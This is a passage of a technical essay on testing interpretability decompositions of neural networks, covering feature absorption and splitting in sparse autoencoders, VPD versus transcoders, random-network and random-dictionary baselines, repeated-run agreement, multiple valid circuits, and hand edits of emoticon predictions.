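Absorption can occur when one feature always comes with another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues first described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024). The word "short" always starts with S, so an accurate dictionary would have one entry for "short" and another for "starts with S", and both would activate on "short". But the activations are sparser if the "short" entry includes the "starts with S" direction and the "starts with S" entry stays off for that word.

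Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four made-up features with perpendicular directions. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, a sparse autoencoder with four entries recovered all of them. The researchers then made one of the rarer features appear only alongside the common one. The entry for the common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present, and the entry for the rarer feature added both directions to the reconstruction.

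For these two features, the correct dictionary has $0.25+0.05=0.30$ active entries per input on average, and the absorbed one has $0.20+0.05=0.25$. This autoencoder's training penalised total activation instead of L0. With directions of length 1, the absorbing entry needs an activation of $\sqrt2$ to write both features, so total activation also falls, from 0.30 to about 0.27. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations exactly.

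The same thing happens in language models. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found an entry that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was inactive on "short", and an entry for that specific word was active instead. The "short" entry pointed only about a fifth as strongly along the S direction as the main entry, but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the "short" entry had by far the largest effect of any entry on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the S direction from the entry, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

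Absorption is dangerous because we usually name an entry after the examples that activate it most strongly, and these don't show where it fails to activate when it should. For instance, someone who used a single entry to detect deceptive text could miss some kinds of deception entirely, while L0 and the reconstruction error both looked normal.

### Measuring absorption and preventing it

To find the gaps, we need a second way to detect the concept. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, to recognise each first letter. They looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the dictionary's main entries for the letter. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other entry clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption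 rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones, with higher rates for larger dictionaries and lower L0. The true rates are probably higher, because the measure doesn't count words that several entries absorb together or words that activate the main entry only weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another position in the text.

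SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, has its own absorption score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains it with ten words that share a first letter. If the main entry misses three of them and other entries cover all three, the score is 30%. The score again requires a concept we already know how to label, so a low score for spelling is weak evidence about absorption in concepts that nobody thought to test.

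The remedy with the clearest mechanism is to train nested dictionaries. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) require the first few entries to reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. In the example above, suppose the smallest group contains only the entry for the common feature. When both features are present, the correct entry misses only the rarer feature and leaves a squared error of 1, while an entry with a gap outputs nothing and leaves an error of 2. The gap therefore adds 1 to this group's error, which may outweigh the benefit of having fewer active entries.

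In a toy model with a hierarchy of features, this method recovered the true features almost perfectly, while an ordinary autoencoder absorbed the general ones. Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 entries had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 entries, the corresponding entry no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own entry. On Gemma-2-2B, the nested dictionaries had much less absorption than ordinary ones at an L0 of 40, but slightly higher reconstruction error. If we judged the dictionaries by L0 and error alone, we would choose the ordinary ones, which had more absorption.

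Other methods change the training data or add a penalty. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) breaks up patterns of words that occur together, which reduced absorption in both models tested. *C²R* (2026) penalises spreading one feature over several entries. Description length can also help, since it favoured the general entry in the animals and birds example, where L0 favoured the gap.

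Sparsity can also merge independent features. Suppose every input shows one of three shapes in one of three colours. Separate entries for the colours and shapes give a dictionary of six with an L0 of 2, while an entry for each combination gives a dictionary of nine with an L0 of 1. In the larger dictionary, "red triangle" and "red square" both include the direction for red. If the original six directions are perpendicular, these two entries have a cosine similarity of 0.5, whereas separate entries would have 0. *Tree SAE* (2026) therefore measures merging by averaging each entry's highest similarity to any other. The measure is indirect, since a network's real features may also share directions.

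### Absorption in weights

The any-subset ablation test doesn't always rule out absorption in a parameter decomposition. Take an identity matrix that passes on two numbers, the strength of "starts with S" and the strength of "short". Most S words arrive as $(1,0)$, and "short" arrives as $(1,1)$. The sensible split has one component per coordinate, and "short" needs both. But consider

$$\theta_{\text{general}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \theta_{\text{specific}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

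These also sum to the identity matrix. Each outputs zero on the other's input, like the per-example components that can pass the test, so each input needs only one of them and the error is zero under every mask. The decomposition is parameter-faithful, its components are rank-one, and its L0 is lower than that of the sensible split, but it still misattributes the S in "short".

This works only because the two strengths always match on "short". On $(1.2, 1)$, the matrix outputs $(1.2, 1)$ but the specific component alone gives $(1,1)$, so we need both components again. So most of the saving would disappear if the strengths varied independently in the data. Comparing Jacobians would reveal the problem even on $(1,1)$, because raising the first number raises the matrix's output but not the specific component's.

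### Splitting

Absorption leaves gaps in a general feature, but splitting can remove it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks. The dictionary then has no entry for punctuation in general, though the model may use that general feature. A larger dictionary has more room for such pieces. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which only a third of a dictionary's entries represented new concepts after it had doubled in size. Splitting without limit would end with one entry per input, as in a lookup table.

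Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with probes limited to a few entries. One autoencoder had separate entries for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and an upper-case "L". A probe using both entries recognised the letter much better than a probe using only one. They count a split when adding an entry raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the absorption rate, this test works only for concepts we can already label.

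Bushnaq and colleagues used a test that needs no labels. They trained VPD with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as their main decomposition (roughly 19,000 to 156,000) and counted how many were active at least once per million tokens. The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 at every size, and L0 and reconstruction error barely changed. For comparison, they trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 units, and nearly all the units were in use at both sizes.

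VPD clearly doesn't use all the subcomponents available to it, which counts strongly against anything close to a lookup table. But even the smallest VPD run had almost three times as many subcomponents as it used, so the test doesn't show what happens when they are scarce. And the growth of the transcoders could be legitimate, if the larger ones found features that the smaller ones had no room for.

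To check for this, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the components' output directions, counting two components as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of the units had more than one match in the larger one, as we would expect if units had split. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. The broad pattern was the same for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

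The figure for the transcoders is good evidence of splitting, but the low figure for VPD is harder to interpret. Between two VPD runs that differ only in their random seed, the average similarity of a subcomponent's output direction to its closest counterpart is only 0.48. Many subcomponents in the smallest run may therefore have had no match in the largest, so they couldn't have had two. A fairer comparison would include only subcomponents with at least one match. Until someone makes that comparison, the flat count is better evidence than the 2.7%.

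### Why ablation discourages splitting

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD avoids splitting because unneeded subcomponents must be removable in any combination. Suppose that the network's real mechanism is a two-by-two identity matrix, which needs at most two subcomponents. A method could replace them with four, pointing along the horizontal axis, the vertical axis and the two diagonals:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

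Each component alone gives the right output for inputs along its own direction, so L0 is 1 on a dataset that contains only such inputs.

For the input $(1,0)$, only the horizontal subcomponent is supposed to matter. If one diagonal stays on, the output is $(1.5, 0.5)$ or $(1.5, -0.5)$, which is too long and points the wrong way. If both stay on, the output is $(2,0)$. Random masks keep producing errors like these, so training has to give the extra subcomponents a higher importance or stop using them.

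The argument is sound for pieces that overlap in this way, but Bushnaq and colleagues' claim that VPD avoids splitting in principle is too strong. The absorbed components for "short" pass the test, and a method could split off other narrow components in the same way if the data left enough directions free. A large and varied dataset leaves few directions free, which probably explains why Bushnaq and colleagues saw no splitting in any model they decomposed, including toy models and a smaller language model.

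### Unfaithful or merely complicated

Olah divides the possible failures of transcoders into a lack of mechanistic faithfulness and a lack of simplicity. A transcoder lacks simplicity, in his sense, if it captures the right mechanism in a needlessly complicated way. He considers this less serious because it makes the mechanism harder to understand but doesn't make what we learn false.

Olah's example of a simplicity problem is a feature with several dimensions that a transcoder approximates accurately with many separate features. Bushnaq and colleagues cite splitting as a case in which a replacement model may learn a different internal structure from the network's. These views are compatible because splitting covers both kinds of failure, and Olah notes that many concerns belong partly to each category.

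We can check by trying to recombine the components. The entries for upper-case and lower-case L together recognise the letter, so little is lost by splitting it. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this necessarily a problem, and the finer division is more useful for some purposes. The four subcomponents of the identity matrix can't all be parts of it, because they sum to twice the matrix. In the Boolean network, no grouping of the shortcut's units recovers the second step, because none of them reads the intermediate values that the real neuron uses.

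Absorption is the hardest of these to classify. We can recover the general feature by collecting the entry for "starts with S" and every entry that has absorbed part of it, and the reconstruction was already correct. But anyone who takes the entry for "short" at face value will conclude that the network derives the first letter from the word's identity, when it may represent the letter separately. Chanin and colleagues also warn that we may need far more entries than expected to describe a behaviour, and we can't tell from the general entry which ones are missing.

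## Testing on new inputs, random networks and repeated runs

A lookup table has components only for the fixed list of inputs used to build it. The easiest way to detect a lookup table is to run the decomposition on inputs that weren't used to make it. This test doesn't require a theory of what a mechanism is.

### New inputs

Our matrix $M$ maps the new input $(0,1)$ to $(0,4)$. The sensible split produces this output with $P_2$ alone. In the lookup table, every component has importance 0 on this input, so the output is $(0,0)$. Switching on whichever component comes closest doesn't help much, because $\theta_b$ gives $(1,2)$ and $\theta_c$ gives $(-1,2)$.

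In VPD, the importance network chooses which components are on for a new input, so a test on new text evaluates the components and that network together. If the error is high, we can search directly for better importance values on the new input, much as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they look for the circuit behind a single prediction. With this search, the lookup table would pass on $(0,1)$, since $\theta_b$ and $\theta_c$ together output $(0,4)$. But it would need two components there, and it needed only one per example on its own data. We should therefore measure L0 as well as error on new inputs.

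VPD passes the basic test because its reported losses, such as 2.94 with only the active subcomponents, come from validation text, where a table of training positions could not achieve them. Before relying on such a result, we should check the validation text for copies of training passages. If the same software licence appeared in both sets, for example, a component that had memorised it would score well on text that wasn't new.

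A wrong mechanism can also do well on new data of the same kind. The wrong mechanism for the absolute value would match every new sample between −1 and 1, because it fails only above 10. The shortcut in the Boolean network failed only when an input took the value 2, and the absorbed components for "short" failed only when the two strengths stopped matching.

So we also need to test on shifted data, and it helps to choose a shift under which the proposed mechanism and its rivals would behave differently. For example, Gao and colleagues gave their model a very long nested list because their explanation implied that the model would close the list wrongly. For a general check, we could decompose a model on English prose and test the decomposition on code, or on text that separates words that normally occur together. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues,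 2026) cites two earlier studies in which autoencoders generalised poorly across tasks, so we can't assume that a good score will carry over.

On shifted data, we compare the decomposition's output with the original network's output, not with the correct answer. If the network gets long lists wrong, a faithful decomposition should get them wrong in the same way. Passing this test rules out alternatives that give different outputs on the data we tried. It can't distinguish between two mechanisms that give the same output on all of that data, such as two ways of multiplying numbers.

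### Changing how the replacement runs

We can also keep the text the same and change how we insert the decomposition into the network. For example, we could replace the four MLPs of VPD's language model with transcoders, either one at a time or all at once. If we replace all four, each transcoder could read either the activations that the original model would have produced (clean inputs) or those that come out of the earlier transcoders, including their errors (error-propagating inputs). Transcoders that copied their MLPs exactly would give the same results in every case.

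VPD beat the usual transcoders on all three counts of active units, but only VPD had trained on the model's final output. For a fairer comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders on the final output as well, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active units per layer, and tested them under conditions that matched their training and conditions that didn't. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD:

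| Method | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on error-propagating inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on error-propagating inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's lead disappears when the transcoders are tested as they were trained. With 16 active units, for example, the transcoders for clean inputs had a rise of about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. In the mismatched tests, however, the transcoders became 3 to 20 times worse, and cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained on error-propagating inputs learns to compensate for the mistakes of earlier transcoders as well as to imitate its MLP. It then makes corrections for errors that are absent from clean inputs. (VPD's rises here are larger than the 0.23 we get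 from its main table of losses, so they are best compared only with the others in this experiment.)

Transcoders trained one layer at a time were steadier. Replacing a single MLP raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Four times the single-MLP increase is 0.52 to 0.76, so the four errors adding up may explain much of the total increase.

The comparison favors VPD more than it appears to. VPD's training masks random subcomponents in random subsets of the matrices, which, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, already includes patterns much like both test conditions. The transcoders weren't trained on such patterns. VPD's stability is still useful to anyone who wants to replace some layers and not others, but a harder test would use a condition that neither method had trained for. VPD, too, was unstable when tested with a long adversarial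 search over masks.

### Decomposing a random network

A lookup table works as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one, because we need only the network's outputs to build it. So a score meant to show that we have found learned mechanisms should be worse on a random network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with several altered versions:

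- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with new random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as each original matrix;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output;
- a noise control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

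They trained autoencoders on each version and took 100 entries from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each entry from examples that activated it, then used the description to judge which marked tokens in other examples activated it. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions.

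Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. Suppose the input is a sparse mixture of concepts, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A random matrix $W$ turns it into $Wx = (WD)z$, a mixture of the same few concepts along new directions. An autoencoder can then find interpretable entries even though the network was never trained. We could even call this a correct description of the random network, since such a network passes on the structure of its input.

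Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate trained models from random ones, which was how widely each entry's activation spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if the features become more abstract. In random models it tended to stay low, with entries responding to one token or a few. They treat this as only a rough measure of abstractness. They also cite two studies that found clearer differences, one on one-layer transformers and one on chess. In their own experiments, the gap in description scores between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models than for the larger ones. They conclude that the average scores fail to show that autoencoders find more in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more.

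The same control would be worth running on parameter decomposition. A random network predicts text badly, so we would have to compare the decomposition's output with the random network's output, not with the text. If VPD also needed about 205 subcomponents to reach the same divergence on the random network, its low L0 on the trained model would be little evidence of what the model had learned. We should also match the scale of the random weights to that of the trained weights, since Heap and colleagues found that rescaled random weights behaved more like the trained model than the untrained starting weights did.

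### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 entries on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, called soft-frozen, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the third, the encoder's directions stayed at their random starting values, so chance largely determined which text activated each entry.

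The soft-frozen autoencoders scored close to the fully trained ones. They scored 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted activations, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a labelled concept with a single entry. On a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

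However, the soft-frozen version can still learn a great deal, so it is much less random than its name suggests. A direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can turn towards it until their cosine similarity is 0.6 without exceeding the limit. By comparison, the best of 73,728 uniformly random directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

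Two of the scores separate trained autoencoders from the fully frozen versions, which are the stricter baseline. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to about 0.6 with either a frozen decoder or a frozen encoder. The editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62 with a frozen decoder. Single-entry detection hardly changed. At an L0 of 225, the trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. The useful figure for a new method is therefore its margin over the fully frozen baselines on each score. Korznikov and colleagues haven't run these baselines on transcoders and don't claim that the same gaps would appear there.

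They also tested whether autoencoders can find features when the true features are known. They made 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated activations from about 20 of them at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries on each input, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. Another kind recovered only three of the 3,200 features in that easier setting, while still explaining about 67% of the variance. Passing this test shows that a method can recover the right parts under favourable conditions, but not that it has done so in a language model, where features may be correlated and the true ones are unknown.

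### Repeating the run

Training starts from random numbers, so running a method twice with different seeds shows how much the result depends on them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on the same activations in the same order. They matched the entries of one autoencoder to those of the other so that the total similarity was as high as possible, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. An entry counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

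Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of the entries were shared between runs on Pythia 160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 entries. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a run appeared in no other. Runs agreed less with larger dictionaries and more with longer training. They also agreed more with the older ReLU autoencoders, which penalise total activation, than with TopK ones. Many of the unshared entries were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A clear description therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same entry. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

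*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examines what the entries that fail to reappear have in common. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, an entry had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Many entries recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The unstable entries tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

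Together, the unstable entries occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and much the same part in every run, so they were not simply noise. Our two-by-two matrix shows how this can happen. One run might describe a plane by its horizontal and vertical directions and another by its diagonals, which span the same plane. A horizontal direction and a diagonal have a cosine similarity of 0.71, which counts as a match under the usual threshold, so matched entries can still differ. Low agreement between individual entries is less worrying if the entries span much the same space in every run, so it makes sense to report both kinds of agreement.

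Bushnaq and colleagues measured agreement by finding the most similar counterpart for each unit in a second run and averaging the similarities:

| Units compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
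| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.61 |

The figure for whole subcomponents makes the runs look less consistent than they are, because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions, and $0.48 \times 0.52$ is only 0.25. Before training, the similarity of whole subcomponents was about 0.01, so the runs agree far more than they would by chance. Still, VPD is clearly less consistent than transcoders trained in the usual way.

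Arbitrary choices within a shared component might explain some of this disagreement, since there are infinitely many ways to split a rank-two matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces. If so, grouping the subcomponents should increase agreement. It did, but only to 0.32. The grouping method was not carefully tuned, so this result isn't conclusive. It would also help to know whether frequently used subcomponents agree better than rare ones, as they tended to in the autoencoders.

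Repeated runs can agree because the network determines the answer or because the method makes the same mistake each time. Our formula for per-example components gives the same lookup table on every run, so high agreement is only limited evidence that a decomposition is correct. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are unsure how much weight to give these similarities, and they consider mechanistic faithfulness more important.

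### Several circuits that pass the same test

An exhaustive search can also produce different answers, even though it involves no randomness. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer on all the validation data.

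Méloux and colleagues then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. On average, 535.8 different interpretations were consistent with a circuit's activations, or about 45,500 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another. They also started from two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. This test is stricter because it involves changing the internal values and checking that the algorithm and the network respond alike. They still found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

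The circuit search found a median of 38 explanations in networks with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, lowered the median, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

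Running a circuit with everything else removed is the joint ablation test, so we can't tell from these results how many circuits would pass the any-subset test. XOR also has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, which leaves many explanations possible. I expect stricter ablations and richer data would reduce the count considerably, though not necessarily to one. Méloux and colleagues tried using simplicity to choose between explanations, but that didn't single one out either.

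Bushnaq and colleagues show in a language model how a stricter test changes which circuit is found. After an opening angle bracket, "u", a comma and "v", their model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. When they searched for the fewest subcomponents that make this prediction with all the others removed, they found a circuit of 14. This circuit failed completely under adversarial masks, and a search that used such masks produced a much larger graph. Removing two of the 14 subcomponents from the original model reduced the probability to 0.046, so the small circuit is part of the computation, though it doesn't account for all of it.

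Finding a second explanation that passes the same test doesn't refute the first. The two may be different coordinates for the same space, like the horizontal and diagonal directions. The network may also contain two routes to the answer, so each explanation is right but incomplete. If the explanations conflict, for example about whether a particular neuron matters when the whole network is running, at most one can be right, and we need an experiment for which they predict different results. If no experiment could distinguish them, we can use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results.

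Non-uniqueness refutes the argument that an explanation must be right because it passed the test. It also weakens any claim to have found *the* features of a model. It does not affect narrower claims, such as that removing a certain component stops the model from closing brackets, because we can test these directly, regardless of the results of other runs.

### Editing the emoticon predictions

If we understand a component, we should be able to change it and get the effect we intended. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their language model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that it would predict "o" after the colon, semicolon or other opening character. They couldn't just make it predict "o" after every colon, because colons have many other uses.

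They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the opening characters of emoticons but hardly at all to the same characters elsewhere, and edited one of them. They left the direction it reads alone and replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the token "o":

$$W' = W - \Big(\vec{U} + \alpha\,\frac{\vec{u}_o}{|\vec{u}_o|}\Big)\vec{V}^\top$$

Here $\vec{u}_o$ is the output direction for "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The new direction has a minus sign because the subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons, and the two negatives cancel.

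For comparison, they trained adapters (small sets of additional weights) for the same matrix, using either 10 or 947 examples of emoticons with 20 tokens of text on each side. Training rewarded predicting "o" and penalised changes to the predictions on the surrounding text. They then measured side effects both on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on text from the whole dataset.

For a given probability of "o", the adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit on both measures. The adapter trained on 10 examples did better than the hand edit near the emoticons, where it had been trained, but worse on the whole dataset. The hand edit is therefore most attractive when we have very few examples and care about the model's behaviour everywhere. Bushnaq and colleagues call the investigation very preliminary. They chose the task because a few subcomponents seemed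 to deal only with emoticons, and they used the first editing technique they tried.

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition in training the adapters and in scoring. They found the emoticons by looking for places where the edited subcomponent was important, so an emoticon that that subcomponent misses, perhaps because one of the other five subcomponents handles it, would not count against the edit. An independently labelled list of emoticons would show how much of the behaviour the edit covers.

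The edit is good evidence that the subcomponent's read direction picks out emoticons in context. But the larger adapter gave better control, although the adapters explain nothing about the model. So successful editing can't replace the other tests, and a fair test of a decomposition should include a simple trained edit as a baseline.

### Comparison with supervised features

Random baselines show what a method can score without finding anything. We can find out what a good score looks like by building a dictionary by hand for a task we already understand. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) did this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses three properties of these sentences: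 the name that appears once, the name that is repeated, and which of them comes first.

They calculated a direction for each value of each property by averaging. The direction for "the single name is Mary", for instance, is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \text{mean activation when the single name is Mary} - \text{overall mean activation}$$

Adding the overall mean and the three relevant directions gives a reconstruction of the activation. Makelov and colleagues then compared this dictionary with sparse autoencoders on three tests:

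- *Reconstruction*: does the model still prefer the right name when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and does it lose that preference when only the overall mean and the reconstruction error remain?
- *Control*: can we change one property, such as the single name, by changing a few features?
- *Interpretation*: do the features that seem to represent a property have the effect on the model that their descriptions imply?

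With some autoencoders trained on these sentences, the researchers could edit the properties about as well as with the supervised dictionary. This is more encouraging than the results with random dictionaries, but it concerns one well-studied task. The supervised dictionary also has to be built by hand from the right properties, and Makelov and colleagues found the choice of properties crucial. For a behaviour nobody has studied, we would first have to identify those properties ourselves, which is much of what we hoped the decomposition would do.

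A lookup table with one entry per sentence would pass the reconstruction test with no error. It could also pass the control test. To change "Mary" to "Alex", we would replace the entry for one sentence with the entry for the same sentence about Alex, if both are in the table. It would do badly on interpretation. If 100 sentences have Mary as the single name, an entry that is active on just one of them has perfect precision but finds only 1% of the cases, so its F1 score is about 0.02.
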